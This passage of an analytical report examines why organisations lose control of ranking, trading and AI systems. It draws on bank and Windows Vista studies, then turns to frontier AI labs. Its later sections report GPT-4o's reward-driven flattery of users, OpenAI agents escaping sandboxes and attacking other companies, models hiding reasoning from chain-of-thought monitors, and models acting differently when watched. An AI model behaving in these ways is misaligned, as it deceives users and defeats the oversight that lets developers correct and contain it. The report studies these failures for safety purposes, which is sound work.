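The final step is still a weighted sum, however, which is why X could cut the reply weight in August 2026. A single weight can have a large effect. In the older system, a user's report had a weight of about −369, so a 0.2 percent chance that the user would report the political jibe would lower its score by about 0.74 points, nearly the whole score.

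X has given up direct control over the inputs. Suppose it wants to show fewer posts from accounts that post 100 times a day. In a system with a feature for posting frequency, an engineer could change how the ranking uses that feature. The new system's weights apply to users' reactions, so no weight corresponds to that kind of account. X could train the model on different data, but this is slow and may change other behaviour. It could also add a rule after the model makes its predictions, but this would bring back some of the manual work it removed.

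A company can also describe a kind of post in ordinary words and have a language model label it, as X already does with Grok. This would let the company control how its system treats almost any kind of post it can describe, but only as well as the model labels them, and Mosseri's difficulty in defining politics would remain.

Removing old rules also has advantages for control. A system with fewer parts has fewer unchecked combinations like the one that kept Facebook's demotions from working. The effect of changing one setting is probably easier to predict when there are 20 settings than when there are 500. So the newer design may leave a company with fewer ways to steer the system but a better idea of what each one does.

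Learned ranking also doesn't prevent crude interventions. An engineer could still multiply the scores of the company owner's posts without understanding the model at all. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* casts doubt on whether publishing part of the code can clarify the long-running accusations that Musk favours his own account.

Cases where a company says it has no working fix will be harder to judge. An engineer could often check that claim for a hand-written rule by reading the code, but for a learned model, staff may have to train a second version and compare the two, which takes time and computing power that a manager has to approve.

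## Which features of an organization predict loss of control?

The trading, advertising and feed cases share some features, such as old code that nobody maintained and the use of a single metric to decide which changes could launch. But case studies can't show that a feature predicts loss of control, because companies that stayed in control may have it too. Testing this requires comparing many organizations, or many parts of one. The best comparisons available come from banks and from Microsoft Windows, so they provide only indirect evidence about ranking and ad systems.

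### Banks that became more complex

In the late 1990s the United States let banks expand into businesses that a 1933 law had closed to them. Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang (2021) treated this change as a natural experiment in *Business complexity and risk management*. A natural experiment is an outside event that affects some organizations much more than others, so researchers can compare them almost as if they had run a trial.

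The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from dealing in securities. From 1987, regulators allowed some bank groups to own a "Section 20" subsidiary, which could do limited securities business. In December 1996 they raised the limit from 10 to 25 percent of the subsidiary's revenue, and in November 1999 Congress abolished the limit. Banks that already owned such a subsidiary had the most to gain from expanding.

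In a 2016 version of the study, Chernobai and colleagues explain how they sorted the banks. They counted each group's subsidiaries in ten financial industries and calculated:

concentration = sum over industries of (subsidiaries in that industry ÷ all subsidiaries)²

A group that owns only banks scores 1. A group with eight banks, an insurance broker and an asset manager scores 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. The researchers expected groups that averaged below 1 before the end of 1996 to become more complex. They couldn't directly measure how complex each bank then became, because banks didn't report the necessary figures for most of the period.

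To measure failures, they counted "operational risk events", which are losses from faulty processes, people or systems rather than from bad loans or falling markets. A commercial database listed the events that had become public and gave the date each one began. The losses emerged about four years after that date on average, so counting by date of discovery would have put many failures in the wrong period.

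The researchers then compared the years 1994 to 1996 with 2000 to 2002:

effect = change in yearly events at diversified banks − change at other banks

Ozdagli, Chernobai and Wang (2018) presented these results for 347 banks:

| Banks that had diversified by 1996 | Extra events per bank per year |
|---|---|
| All | 0.24 |
| Owners of a Section 20 subsidiary | 1.53 |
| The rest | 0.05 |

At the banks that hadn't diversified, the yearly count rose by only 0.01, so nearly all of the effect came from the banks that the old rules had held back most.

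Failures rose more at the Section 20 owners than at securities firms, which the 1933 limits on banks had never covered, so the increase probably wasn't just because securities dealing is riskier than lending. Failures rose in the banks' old business as well as the new one, which suggests that expansion weakened management across the whole bank. The researchers found no effect when they ran the same comparison on 1991 to 1996, before the main changes.

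Size is harder to rule out as an explanation, because Section 20 owners were among the biggest banks in the country. The result held when the researchers paired each of the 18 owners with the most similar other bank they could find, but the typical owner was still about four times as large as the typical bank in the comparison group. Big banks attract more lawsuits and press coverage, so more of their failures become public, although the 2018 version includes a check for media coverage.

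The banks might also have knowingly accepted more failures in return for higher profits, which would not be a loss of control. Ozdagli and colleagues found no lasting improvement in the banks' performance and concluded that managers had failed. The 2016 version found better performance in its main test, though not reliably among banks closer in size. So the evidence that failures rose is stronger than the evidence about why managers allowed them to.

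The study also provides little evidence about software. Its main analysis covered fraud, mistreatment of customers and processing errors, but left out system failures, which made up only 2 percent of events in a 2008 international survey of bank losses.

### Predicting which parts of Windows would fail

Several thousand engineers worked on Microsoft's Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code compiled into 3,404 files called binaries. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili tried to predict which binaries would fail in the six months after release, using eight measures of the people who had written them and how they worked.

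Three of the measures count how many engineers had edited the binary, how many of those engineers had since left Microsoft, and how many edits were made in total. The other five describe ownership. One is the lowest level of the hierarchy at which a single person's team made more than three quarters of the edits. Another is the number of divisions that each made more than a tenth of the edits.

The reasoning is that people who share a piece of code have to coordinate, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of people:

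pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Binaries carried over into Windows Vista from earlier versions had an average of 31 engineers each. Only two of those 31 had worked on the same binary in Windows Server 2003, the previous release.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to a random two thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest, and did this 50 times. They judged it by two numbers:

precision = failure-prone parts flagged ÷ all parts flagged

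recall = failure-prone parts flagged ÷ all failure-prone parts

A model could get perfect recall by flagging every binary, or perfect precision by flagging a single obvious case, but it would then score badly on the other measure. The researchers also built five models for comparison, using standard measures of the code and its testing. The last three columns below convert the published percentages into counts per 100 failure-prone parts.

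| Model based on | Precision | Recall | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | 86.2% | 84.0% | 84 | 16 | 13 |
| Amount of code changed | 78.6% | 79.9% | 80 | 20 | 22 |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% | 66 | 34 | 17 |
| Dependencies between parts | 74.4% | 69.9% | 70 | 30 | 24 |
| Share of code that tests ran | 83.8% | 54.4% | 54 | 46 | 11 |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% | 63 | 37 | 22 |

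Knowing who wrote a binary was more useful for prediction than knowing how complicated it was, or even how many bugs testers had already found in it. This result is impressive, but the comparison didn't fully separate people from code, because the number of edits counts as an organizational measure in the first model and as a measure of code change in the second.

The result also doesn't show that scattered ownership causes faults. A binary's difficulty may explain both why it needs help from many teams and why it fails. A manager can still use the prediction to decide where to test hardest, but can't assume that a reorganization would reduce the faults. The study covers one product from one company, and because the model needed all eight measures together, it doesn't provide a figure for unclear ownership alone.

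### Do independent risk managers help?

Banks employ people whose job is to restrain traders and executives. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether banks that give those people more power suffer smaller disasters. They studied 72 large American bank groups from 1995 to 2010 and built an index from six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
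- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- the chief risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

Pay is a sensible proxy for power here, since a bank is unlikely to ignore someone it pays very highly.

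The main measure of danger was "tail risk", a bank's average share price fall on its worst 5 percent of trading days, or about 12 days a year. Across banks, this averaged 4.7 percent. A bank whose risk management index was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between banks, had 5.4 to 13.2 percent less tail risk the following year, which would reduce a 4.7 percent fall to between 4.1 and 4.4 percent. Banks with stronger risk management in 2005 and 2006 also did better in the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

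But a cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk manager and take fewer risks, without one causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli argued from further tests that caution can't explain the whole result, but they accepted that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a sharper test possible by requiring listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. Neither requirement reduced risk, and one comparison gave weak evidence that chief risk officers increased it.

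The two findings are compatible because a law can create a post without giving its holder any power. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer, under their broad definition, so having one could no longer explain differences between banks. The later study's results also apply mainly to banks near the two thresholds, and the largest banks may differ.

Appointing a chief risk officer could even backfire. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin and two co-authors, 2017) suggests that chief risk officers encouraged banks to buy new and risky derivatives. The officers wanted the highest return for a given amount of risk, and the derivatives seemed to offer it. Having a risk officer may also have made other managers feel freer to take risks.

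### Overseers inside recommender teams

Recommender teams have overseers too. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers and scientists who built recommenders at seven large technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. The 2022 interviews covered fairness, such as whether a system treats groups of users or creators evenly, rather than control in general.

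Every company had a fairness team, but it usually joined a project only after the new model was live. Most of the engineers could choose whether to follow its advice. Some of the advice used terms they didn't know or concerned a design they had already replaced. None of the engineers spent more than 10 percent of their time on fairness.

The same engineers had a very different relationship with the legal team. The lawyers joined at the start, when the engineers were asking for data, and told them clearly what they couldn't use. "If they said 'no,' then it is a clear 'no,'" one engineer told the researchers. The engineers mostly liked working with the lawyers, even though the lawyers could stop them. Early involvement and authority may matter at least as much as technical knowledge, although legal questions about data also tend to have clearer answers than questions about fairness.

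The interviews also show why these systems are hard to predict. As with trading algorithms, old data can't fully test a recommender, because people's reactions depend on what it shows them. Teams therefore kept finding unfairness after launch and typically wrote more than five new metrics for each project. About half of the interviewees had trouble reusing their company's earlier metrics, because the company had kept the code but nobody had written down the reasoning behind it.

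Yan and colleagues recruited some of these 11 volunteers through their own contacts and didn't measure whether any of the systems failed. The interviews can suggest how a company loses track of a recommender, but they can't show how common this is or which companies are most at risk.

### Hidden dependencies between models

Machine learning gives a company another way to lose track of its own system. In the 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, D. Sculley and other Google engineers argued that the model is often a small part of the whole system, and that most of the long-term trouble comes from the connections between the parts. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean shortcuts that save time now but create more work later.

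In ordinary software, engineers can usually change one part without disturbing the rest if they keep the boundaries between parts clear. A learned model weakens those boundaries because it adjusts to everything it receives, including other models' mistakes. Suppose one team's model predicts a 4 percent chance of a click when the true chance is 2 percent. A second team trains its own model on these predictions, and that model learns to halve them. Then the first team fixes its error:

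| | First model predicts | Second model uses | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| After the fix | 2% | 1% | 2% |

The first team has improved its model and broken the second team's, but its own tests would show only the improvement. If the second team never said it was using the predictions, the first team wouldn't know whom to warn. Sculley and his colleagues called such users "undeclared consumers" and recommended controlling who can read a model's output.

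Models can also influence each other even when their code isn't connected, as rival firms' trading algorithms do through prices. The Google engineers warned about old experimental code that stays in a live system, and cited Knight Capital's loss as an example.

The paper draws on engineers' experience and has no statistics on how often the problems it describes happen. The nearest figures are for Vista, where dependencies between parts predicted failures fairly well, though less well than measures of the organization did. A program could list those dependencies by reading the code, but it would miss the ones that most worried Sculley and his colleagues. That is why Instagram's inventory of its models was useful even before it helped catch any faults.

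### How warning signs come to seem normal

People who see a warning repeatedly can also gradually stop treating it as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed, letting hot gas escape.

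The engineers had known about damage to the seals for years. Their design assumed that hot gas would not erode the O-rings, but they found erosion on one after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated, concluded that the ring had plenty of material to spare, and kept flying. Later flights brought more damage, and each time they analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. Every safe return seemed to confirm that judgment, and damage that had once contradicted the design came to be expected. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance".

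The evening before the launch, with a very cold morning forecast, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. That flight had the worst leak they had seen, but they couldn't prove that cold was the cause. NASA managers challenged the engineers, and the company's managers overruled them.

Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the rules, whereas many people had concluded that they knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. In her account, schedule pressure acted less visibly, by shaping what everyone regarded as normal. If she is right, someone looking at old records can easily mistake this process for unwillingness, because the records show that people knew about a problem and carried on, but may not show that they had stopped seeing it as one.

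An automated alert can drift in the same way. Suppose a company's software raises an alarm when views of harmful posts are 10 percent higher than in the previous month. If views rise by 8 percent every month, the alarm never sounds, even though views reach 2.5 times their starting level after a year (1.08¹² ≈ 2.5). The alarm would have sounded in the second month if the software had compared each month with a fixed starting point.

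Vaughan studied one case in great detail, and a critic could say that almost any organization tolerates some known faults. Engineers couldn't fly a shuttle or run a feed if they stopped for every surprise. Her account explains how they can tolerate a serious fault, but not how to tell in advance which faults are serious.

### Six candidate features

The table combines the cases and the statistics. "Moderate" means that at least one comparison of many organizations or units supports the feature as a predictor. "Weak" means that the comparisons are mixed, indirect or unfavourable.

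| Feature | Supporting cases | Statistical evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Knight's reused flag; Facebook's boosts that cancelled its demotions | Failures rose at banks that expanded (Chernobai and colleagues) | Moderate |
| Unclear ownership | Knight's unread emails; Citigroup's handover between desks | Team structure predicted faults in Vista (Nagappan and colleagues) | Moderate |
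| Overseers without technical knowledge | Perhaps Knight's compliance review | Mixed: powerful risk managers go with lower risk (Ellul and Yerramilli), but compulsory ones had no effect (Balasubramanyan and colleagues) | Weak |
| Rewards tied to one metric | Facebook's points for comments; Instagram's break reminder | No link between chief executives' pay incentives and tail risk (Ellul and Yerramilli) | Weak |
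| Narrow learning from incidents | Knight's 2011 repair; Citigroup's block on large baskets, in New York but not London | Banks hit hard in 1998 did not strengthen their controls more than others (Ellul and Yerramilli) | Weak |
| No automatic stop | Knight, with Citigroup as a partial contrast | None | Untested for how often failures happen, strong for how large fast ones become |

Technical knowledge gets a low grade partly because nobody has isolated its effect. It accounts for only one of the six facts in Ellul and Yerramilli's index. In 69 percent of their yearly observations, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance. Disasters were much less common than that, so a lack of technical knowledge is not enough to cause one.

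The grade for rewards may be too harsh. Ellul and Yerramilli examined the pay of bank chief executives, not of the engineers who tune a system, and that pay depends on the bank's share price, which reflects much more than one narrow measure. Facebook's experience is good evidence that a single metric can distort what a company builds. But in several of the cases, managers understood the trade-off and chose the metric, so rewards may predict unwillingness better than they predict loss of control.

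The evidence on narrow learning comes from the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Banks with heavy losses that year had weaker risk management afterwards than other banks, and didn't improve it any faster. Heavy losses therefore don't automatically lead to better controls. This doesn't establish that the failure to learn caused later losses, although Ellul and Yerramilli cite separate research in which the institutions that did worst in 1998 were also among the worst performers in 2007 and 2008.

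An automatic stop is a special case because it limits the damage from faults rather than preventing them. No study compares firms with and without one, but Citigroup's typing error comes close to an experiment. The same order met hard and soft blocks within moments, and the hard blocks stopped part of it while the soft blocks stopped none. An automatic stop does much less against a slow failure like Two Sigma's.

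### How far to trust the table

The cases in the second column are nearly all failures, so any feature they share may look more important than it is. In an invented example, 50 out of 1,000 companies lose control of a system in a given year, and 40 of those 50 have unclear ownership. Whether unclear ownership predicts loss of control depends on how common it is among the other 950 companies, which never make the news.

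| Share of the other 950 with unclear ownership | Chance of losing control with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.4% | 1.3% |
| 60% | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Unclear ownership strongly predicts failure in the first row but is useless as a predictor in the last, even though the 50 failures are identical in both. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth for companies that run feeds, ad systems or trading algorithms. The bank and Vista studies avoid this problem because they include the banks and binaries that didn't fail.

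Hindsight is a separate problem. After Knight's loss, it is easy to see that nobody owned the old code, but an investigator could probably find some unowned code at a healthy firm too, and would have no reason to write about it. Features like "unclear ownership" are so vague that someone looking for them could find them in almost any failure. The Vista researchers guarded against this by having software calculate their measures from personnel and code records, and Ellul and Yerramilli did so by comparing each year's risk with the previous year's index. Nobody took such precautions when choosing the cases in the table, and Perrow's theory of normal accidents has the same weakness.

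The biggest leap is applying findings about banks and operating systems to optimization systems. Everyone agrees that a Windows crash is a failure, but a count of crashes would miss a feed that raises its objective by promoting insults. None of the statistical studies measured how good an objective was, and a bad proxy was central to Facebook's trouble in 2018, so the case studies are better evidence on this point.

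Unclear ownership probably carries over best, because engineers have to coordinate whatever they are building. But the Vista measures would need to change, since they count the people who edit a program's code. A recommender's behaviour can change without any edit to its code if another team alters the data it learns from, so researchers would also have to count the teams that supply the data.

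## Do companies building advanced AI have better control?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The training software is an optimization system in the strict sense, because it repeatedly adjusts the model to raise a score called the reward. The trained model then chooses its own actions, such as writing answers and code or, when it works as an agent, operating other software to carry out long tasks. A company can therefore understand its training software well and still not know what the trained model will do.

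These companies have some advantages over Knight Capital and Facebook. OpenAI and Anthropic both started with safety as a stated aim, and they pay people to look for failures of control. They have also publicly described several of their own failures.

### An update that flattered its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

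OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, software rates them, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that rate highly. The rating combines several signals, much as a feed's score combines predicted reactions:

reward = sum of (weight × signal)

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

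In an invented example, a user asks about a poor business plan, and the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6. Users would give a thumbs-up to 60 percent of the honest replies and 90 percent of the flattering ones. One change adds the thumbs-up rate to the score with a weight of 0.5. Another, made for a different reason, raises the main signal's score for the flattering reply to 0.7.

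| Changes made | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Clicks only | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Both | 1.10 | 1.15 |

The honest reply wins after either change alone but loses after both, so testing the changes separately would not reveal the problem.

OpenAI tested the combined model with good results, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But that test measured thumbs-up clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win approval and then judged it partly by approval, which is close to what Facebook did with its points for comments.

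Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of them mentioned sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company gave more weight to its good metrics than to the testers' vague impression, which it later called the wrong decision. Ignorance explains most of the failure, but OpenAI also chose to give the testers' concerns little weight.

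By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. This worked because the older model was sound, unlike Knight's older code, which contained the fault.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised a specific test for sycophancy and, for some updates, an earlier trial with volunteers. These changes go further than Knight's repairs after its 2011 loss because they cover faults OpenAI had not yet seen. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found the company's first statement thin, compared its second to a good report on a service outage.

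### xAI's two explanations

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked it about other things. The next day, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, bypassing the company's review. The change was an instruction to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent staff from changing them without review, and have people monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

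Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks. This time xAI blamed an update to code that sat between X and the language model. The update had put outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. These instructions told Grok not to worry about offending people who were politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so its replies to extremist posts could be extremist too.

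The May failure resembles Two Sigma's, since in both one person could alter a live system without approval. The July failure is closer to Knight's, because an update activated old code that nobody meant to run. However, someone reading Power Peg's code could tell what it would do, which wasn't true of Grok's old instructions. Although they were in plain English, xAI said it had to run experiments to find which lines were causing the trouble.

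Both explanations come from xAI alone, and the second omits that, days before the July failure, the company had added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line afterwards. The company had therefore been pushing Grok in roughly this direction, and at least part of the failure looks like an overshoot, as when Twitter's engineers multiplied the scores of Musk's posts.

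### How quickly can OpenAI stop a model?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal security test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Thousands of agents escaped and hundreds joined the attack, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that an internal service failed on July 4 and that OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day. But Kahn writes that the company didn't discover the attack on Hugging Face until July 20. If both dates are right, OpenAI discovered the attack about two weeks after the first sign of a problem.

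OpenAI then stopped some training for two weeks, which Fortune (2026) described as the company's first pause in development over safety. Its new safeguards included stricter isolation and faster alerts (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*). The company said that these safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face, and that it had also judged an unreleased model, Astra, to be a "Critical" cybersecurity risk.

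On September 20 another agent in training gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

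| Incident | Until someone able to act knew | From then until the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | Almost no time | Up to 45 minutes |
| Citigroup, 2022 | About 10 minutes | Under 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | About 3 days | About 2 days |
| OpenAI's training run, 2026 | 18 minutes at most | About 2.5 hours |

The September incident did far less damage than Knight's, but like Knight, OpenAI lost time between noticing the fault and ending it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

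In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a remedy. A central system can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model also halts if the central system breaks down. On September 20, an order from the first person to see the alert would have ended the run after about 19 minutes. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $6 million in 35 seconds.

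The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and nobody at Knight was responsible for giving it. OpenAI's monitoring should also stop a run automatically if a model reaches the internet, but an automatic stop failed in September. The company says its strongest models now continually test the barriers around its research systems. That is a better check than a written procedure, though it tests only for weaknesses those models can find.

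The pauses were also easier to order than a full shutdown at Knight would have been. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for developers kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), so the company didn't have to turn away customers. But it gave up research time while its rivals carried on. It also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) quotes the company as saying it expects to pause again.

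### What the companies can see

Unlike a feed, a language model often writes out its reasoning before it acts. Companies use other models to read this reasoning and check each action. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended (*Technical primer*, 2026). In control theory terms, monitorability is a practical form of observability.

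In December 2026 the institute reported that this advantage is shrinking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarizes tests of models before their release. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down its reasoning. A monitor that reads written reasoning can't check steps the model leaves out. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong student about six minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

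Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this without instructions. It still considers monitoring useful, and a long real-world task may need more written reasoning than a mathematics problem. But it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the institute's researchers had expected.

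OpenAI's own research also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing, and that later stages can give it more control over what it writes. Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability. Facebook could have built better measurements of its feed at any time, whereas OpenAI expects one of its main measurements to get worse as its product improves.

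The companies have also learned of some incidents late. According to 北京商报, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which a model had got out of the test environment. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government statistics site in June 2026, but that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI may have known for part of that time, in which case it was slow to disclose the incident as well as to detect it. It found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records.

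### Predicting and steering the next model

In the same month as the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI learned that its tests before deployment had missed new kinds of failure in a model trained for very long tasks. The failures appeared when it let some staff use the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused access and used the failures to build new tests. This is how a careful company should respond, and the trial kept the problem away from the public. But OpenAI still found the failures by running the model, as recommender teams do, because nobody could forecast the model's behaviour from its design.

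Steering has similar limits. 北京商报 reports that the model in the September incident escaped even though its training already penalized that kind of escape. OpenAI abandoned the run and planned a new one with extra measures. The company accepts that it can't yet rely on training alone to prevent harm during research, so at that stage it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. Facebook could be sure that the angry reaction no longer counted once it set the reaction's weight to zero, but no setting has such a certain effect on a model's tendency to break rules.

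In late 2026, Anthropic had difficulty judging how fast its models were changing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, placed staff at the company for eleven weeks and reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the numbers. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI's help with the research caused most of the acceleration. Its only payment from Anthropic was free use of the company's models.

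METR also reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report on AI speeding up AI research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

METR (2026) had already found that the same part of the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk. METR (2026) reviewed a separate Anthropic report on sabotage more favorably, finding its evidence generally clear.

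METR published its review of the July models on November 5, about 16 weeks after the date it assessed. If progress had doubled in speed, the models gained as much in that time as they previously would have in 32 weeks. Measurement is also getting harder, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports for models already on the market.

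Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the assessment as a sign that AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year, and readers who doubt that can't examine most of the evidence behind it.

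### What the staff think

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, 2026, draws on more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that internal tests had shown those models to be difficult or even impossible to contain. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff also told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

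OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Two dozen anonymous sources can't show what most employees believe, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. The Facebook documents had a similar weakness. Still, OpenAI's two pauses, its withheld model and the institute's tests all fit what the sources described. The replies don't dispute the central claim that these companies have models they can't yet release safely.

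### Where the comparison with feeds and trading holds

The GPT-4o update shows that frontier companies have the same trouble with proxies as Facebook. They also have Knight's problem with speed. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's November document mentions 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If each agent took one action every ten seconds, staff would face 1,000 actions a second, compared with Knight's average of 1,500 trades a second. People can't review that many actions, so other software has to.

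Competition weakens restraint in both settings. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety rules allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced its first pause in August 2026, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, but a company in a race has an obvious motive to reach that conclusion. OpenAI has since proposed that all developers accept the same safety checks before they exceed agreed limits, because a company that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Meta used a similar argument about time limits for teenagers.

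### Where it understates the problem

A feed can only reorder posts and a router can only send orders, so a company can list in advance much of the harm they could do, and count it. A general-purpose agent can write software, send messages and use other companies' systems, so nobody can list all the harm it could do. It also has no equivalent of the simple check on orders that the SEC suggested for Knight.

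A language model may also detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently, which would make good test results weaker evidence about ordinary use. AISI found that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them. A ranking formula, by contrast, works the same way for users in an A/B test as for everyone else, apart from the change being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way until 2015, but Volkswagen's engineers had deliberately programmed them to do so. An AI model may develop this behaviour without its company intending it, and the company has to find out through further tests, which have the same weakness.

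### Where it overstates the problem

Frontier companies put more effort into control than the feed companies did. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* puts the computing power that OpenAI is giving up at 20 percent. That is far above the 0.15 percent of revenue in Meta's guidance on scam ads, though computing power and revenue aren't the same thing. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work after its own incidents.

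These companies also publish more about their failures. OpenAI described the September incident within five days. The public learned the details of Knight's failure from a regulator the following year, and the details of Facebook's from a leak. Any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and a safety committee settles disagreements. Comparing counts of known failures is therefore unfair, because a company that looks for and reports incidents will look worse than one that does neither.

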